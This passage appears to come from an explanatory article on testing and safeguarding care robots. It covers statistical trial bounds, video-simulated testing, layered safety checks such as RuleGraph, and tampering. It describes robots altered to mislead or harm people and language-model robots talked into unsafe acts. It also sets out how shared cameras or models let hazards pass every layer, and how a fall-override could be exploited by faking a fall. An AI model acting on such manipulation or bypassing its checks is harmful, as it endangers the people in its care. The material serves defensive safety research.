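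Suppose that none of the care robot's options endangers life, and that an option violates "avoid serious harm" if it has more than a 10% chance of serious injury. Standing still (30%) and putting the soup down first (25%) both violate it. If a scald doesn't count as serious, the catch has only a 5% chance, so the robot chooses it. If a scald does count, all three options violate the property, so autonomy is the deciding factor and the robot obeys the order to keep away. The program reasons correctly in both cases, but Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the step that turns a real situation into such yes-or-no facts.

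A system can reason correctly from correct facts and still follow bad rules, as the smart home that would not evacuate did. Dennis and Fisher therefore also check specific scenarios. For an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing, they ranked harm to people as the worst outcome and damage to property as the least bad. The possible sites were an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people. The checker tried every combination of available sites to make sure, for example, that the aircraft used the road only when no empty field was available. This tests the rules themselves, but somebody has to think of the scenario and decide the right answer.

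### How much a clean record proves

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no list of rules to search. Dennis and Fisher note that formal results about purely learned systems depend on strong assumptions about probability, which leaves testing as the main alternative.

If a robot fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

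(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%.

| Claim about the robot | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1 in 100 falls | 300 falls |
| It mistakes fewer than 1 in 190 ordinary movements for a fall | 570 movements |
| It causes less than one serious accident per million hours | 3 million hours |

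The care robot needed a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 190 to do more good than harm. Testers could collect 570 ordinary movements quite quickly, but a robot's false-alarm rate has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. A robot with a true rate of 1 in 500 would raise at least one false alarm in about two out of three such tests.

Rare accidents are much harder to rule out. Running around the clock, one robot would take 342 years to reach three million hours, and a thousand robots would take 125 days. One accident in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

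The trials also have to resemble the robot's actual use. A thousand robots in identical test kitchens largely repeat the same trial, and trials run before a software update tested what is in effect a different robot. This makes developmental learning harder to check, because a robot that keeps learning at home keeps changing the behaviour that the trials measured.

Some affective designs can be checked by proof. Guilt in Arkin's helicopter never falls during a mission, so a checker could prove that the software doesn't return a withdrawn weapon unless an operator overrides it. Yoshida and Man's agents have to be tested in trials because, although anyone can read the formula that links one agent's state to another's, the agents' behavior depends on the network trained with it.

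### Testing robots in generated video

Simulation can supply more trials, provided that robots behave in it as they do in reality. In December 2025, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using a video-generating model that they trained further on recordings of robots. Given the current camera images and a planned series of arm positions, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The VLA responds to these images with new movements, the model generates the results, and this repeats for eight seconds.

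The researchers compared the generated episodes with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a VLA and five tasks. The model ranked the versions well, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would cause the most trouble. Extra soft toys on the table mattered least, a coloured cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The videos showed one reason for the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

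For safety, the team looked for hazards that an order alone wouldn't reveal. Told to "grab the red block" quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside it. Told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same things when the researchers set up both scenes with props. These findings are useful, and the tests put nobody at risk. But the team used the 1,600 trials mainly to measure whether the robot completed its task. It gives examples of unsafe behaviour but doesn't count how many dangers the model missed or wrongly predicted.

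The model is weakest at simulating contact, which is what a care robot would most need it to simulate. It has particular trouble with small objects, and in one video an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another. An eight-second episode is long enough to show a fall, but catching someone is mostly contact. Simulating three million hours would take 1.35 billion such episodes, and even if the robot never failed in any of them, that would only bound its failure rate inside the simulation. Generated video is therefore better for finding faults than for showing that there are none.

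### Turning a safe robot into a harmful one

A robot that passes every test can still become dangerous if somebody changes it afterwards. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how small the change can be. One NAO robot helped another, which stood in for a human, choose between two buttons on the floor. Only the helper had been told which button earned a reward. About once a second, it predicted the results of doing nothing, going to either button or pointing at either one. It calculated a score for the human, h, and one for itself, e, and a single line of code determined which score it tried to maximise.

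| Score maximised | What the helper did |
|---|---|
| h | Pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| e | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| −h | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

The stand-in always followed the helper's advice, whereas a person would presumably stop doing so after losing a few times. The main point still holds, because a robot needs the same predictions to help people as to manipulate them.

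Rules are easy to reverse in this way, since anyone with access to a constitution can delete a line or insert a "not". The change is also easy to find, because a reader can compare the text with the approved version, and an engineer can rerun the proof for coded rules.

Learned habits take more work to reverse. Someone could retrain the robot in *SafeVLA* by rewarding violations instead of penalising them, but they would need the training system and the computing time. The change would be harder to detect, because the altered network would still look like a long list of numbers. Inspectors would have to find the change in the robot's behaviour, and they might miss one that affected only a rare situation.

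Artificial feeling is close to Vanderelst and Winfield's example, because the strength of the coupling is a number whose sign can be reversed. At a coupling of 1, the care robot makes the catch. At −1, it stands still, because its owner's injuries then improve its internal state by 3.0, compared with 2.5 if it puts the soup down first, while the catch worsens its state by 0.1. If the coupling acts only during training, as in Yoshida and Man's agents, reversing it requires retraining. In both cases, feeling gives no special protection against tampering, and a robot that is good at recognising distress is also well equipped to cause it.

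Vanderelst and Winfield considered making a robot confirm its rules with a secure server before it can operate. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that prevention requires law as well as engineering. A similar check could compare a digital fingerprint of the robot's files with that of the approved version. It would detect a changed rule, network or coupling equally well, but it wouldn't show whether the approved version was safe. It also wouldn't help against misuse that leaves the files unchanged. As Sermanet and colleagues point out, people have already talked commercial robots run by language models into unsafe behaviour.

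### Layers for different failures

Since each kind of check leaves gaps, designers combine approaches. The simplest combination puts a learned policy under a fixed limit, such as a cap on force or a protective stop. The safety layer in *VLSA* is more selective, correcting the VLA's movement only when the gripper is about to hit an obstacle. It represents the gripper and each obstacle as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). The layer doesn't affect the overall plan, so it wouldn't stop the robot from putting a phone in a bowl of water.

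The "safety brain" that Sermanet and colleagues propose would deal with the phone. It would be a separate, guarded module between the model that talks to people and the robot's body. It would check each instruction against a constitution before passing it on, and would also check what the robot says to its user. Commands from someone who had manipulated the main model or taken over the remote controls would still have to pass this check. The researchers have tried secondary constitution checks but have not built the whole module, and they stress that it needs trustworthy camera images.

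A check that can only accept or reject a whole request can make the robot less useful. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, October 2026) presents RuleGraph, a planner that drops the dangerous part of a request and completes the rest. When asked to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open, it plans only to put the mitt on the counter.

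RuleGraph first turns six general principles, such as never harming anyone, into rules for the objects in the room. It splits the request into parts and checks whether each is acceptable in context and whether harmless parts become dangerous together. It then derives a goal from the acceptable parts. It writes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans in pairs, checking each result, until one plan satisfies every rule. The judge receives the plan but not the planner's justification, so a persuasive justification can't get a bad plan approved.

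Taheri and colleagues tested it on 97 long requests, most of which mixed safe and dangerous parts.

| Method | Carried out the dangerous part | Handled the request correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 requests in a separate set that contained no danger, so it didn't avoid failures by refusing everything. By the 3/n rule, though, zero failures in 97 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and that estimate assumes future requests resemble these. The plans ran in a symbolic simulator, which doesn't model spills or slipping grippers.

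RoboGuard's failures show how an early mistake can defeat a formal check. A language model writes RoboGuard's safety conditions in logic, and a program then verifies the plan against them. In the oven case, the model wrote a condition that forbade turning the oven off. The program correctly enforced this condition and approved the dangerous plan.

### When the layers fail together

| Layer | What it can catch | What gets past it |
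|---|---|---|
| Cap on force or speed | Violent movement, whatever the cause | Harm without force, such as serving peanuts |
| Collision filter | An arm about to hit something the robot has detected | Undetected objects and dangerous plans |
| Verified rules | A bad choice based on correct beliefs | Wrong beliefs and bad rules |
| Safety brain | Dangerous commands from a faulty or manipulated main model | Hazards missing from the images or misjudged by its own model |
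| Planner such as RuleGraph | The dangerous part of a mixed request | Hazards missing from its description of the room |

Most of these layers depend on the same view of the room. Suppose a robot has three layers, each of which misses 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of hazards get past all three. If half of each layer's misses happen because something is blocking a camera they share, at least 5% get through, which is fifty times as many. Adding a fourth layer that uses the same camera would hardly help, because it would miss the same 5%.

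Layers can share a model too. In the main tests, every component of RuleGraph ran on GPT-4o. When Taheri and colleagues switched them all to a Gemini model, the planner still blocked every attack in a set of 70, so its success doesn't depend on one particular model. But in both versions, the judge used the same model as the planner. If that model doesn't classify a carbon monoxide detector as a safety device, the planner may propose moving the detector and the judge may approve the proposal. A judge that used another developer's model would probably share fewer of the planner's mistakes, though models trained on similar data may still have some in common.

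A cap on force is valuable partly because it can work from sensors in the joints, without a camera or language model. Touch sensors or a second camera at another angle could make the other layers more independent. RuleGraph's repeated checks take time. With eight relevant rules, it can need 15 rounds of planning and judging, each with at least two model calls. That delay may be acceptable before the robot starts a task such as making soup, but it is too long when the robot has to respond to its owner falling.

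Even independent layers can increase harm when the robot must act to keep someone safe. If three such layers each wrongly block 10% of catches, only 73% go ahead. If the robot stands still when a catch is blocked, the expected harm rises from 0.9 to about 1.47, even if it notices every fall. A designer could add a verified rule that suspends the other vetoes during a fall and leaves only the cap on force, set high enough to hold a person. More catches would then succeed, but anyone who could fake a convincing fall could switch off most of the robot's safeguards.
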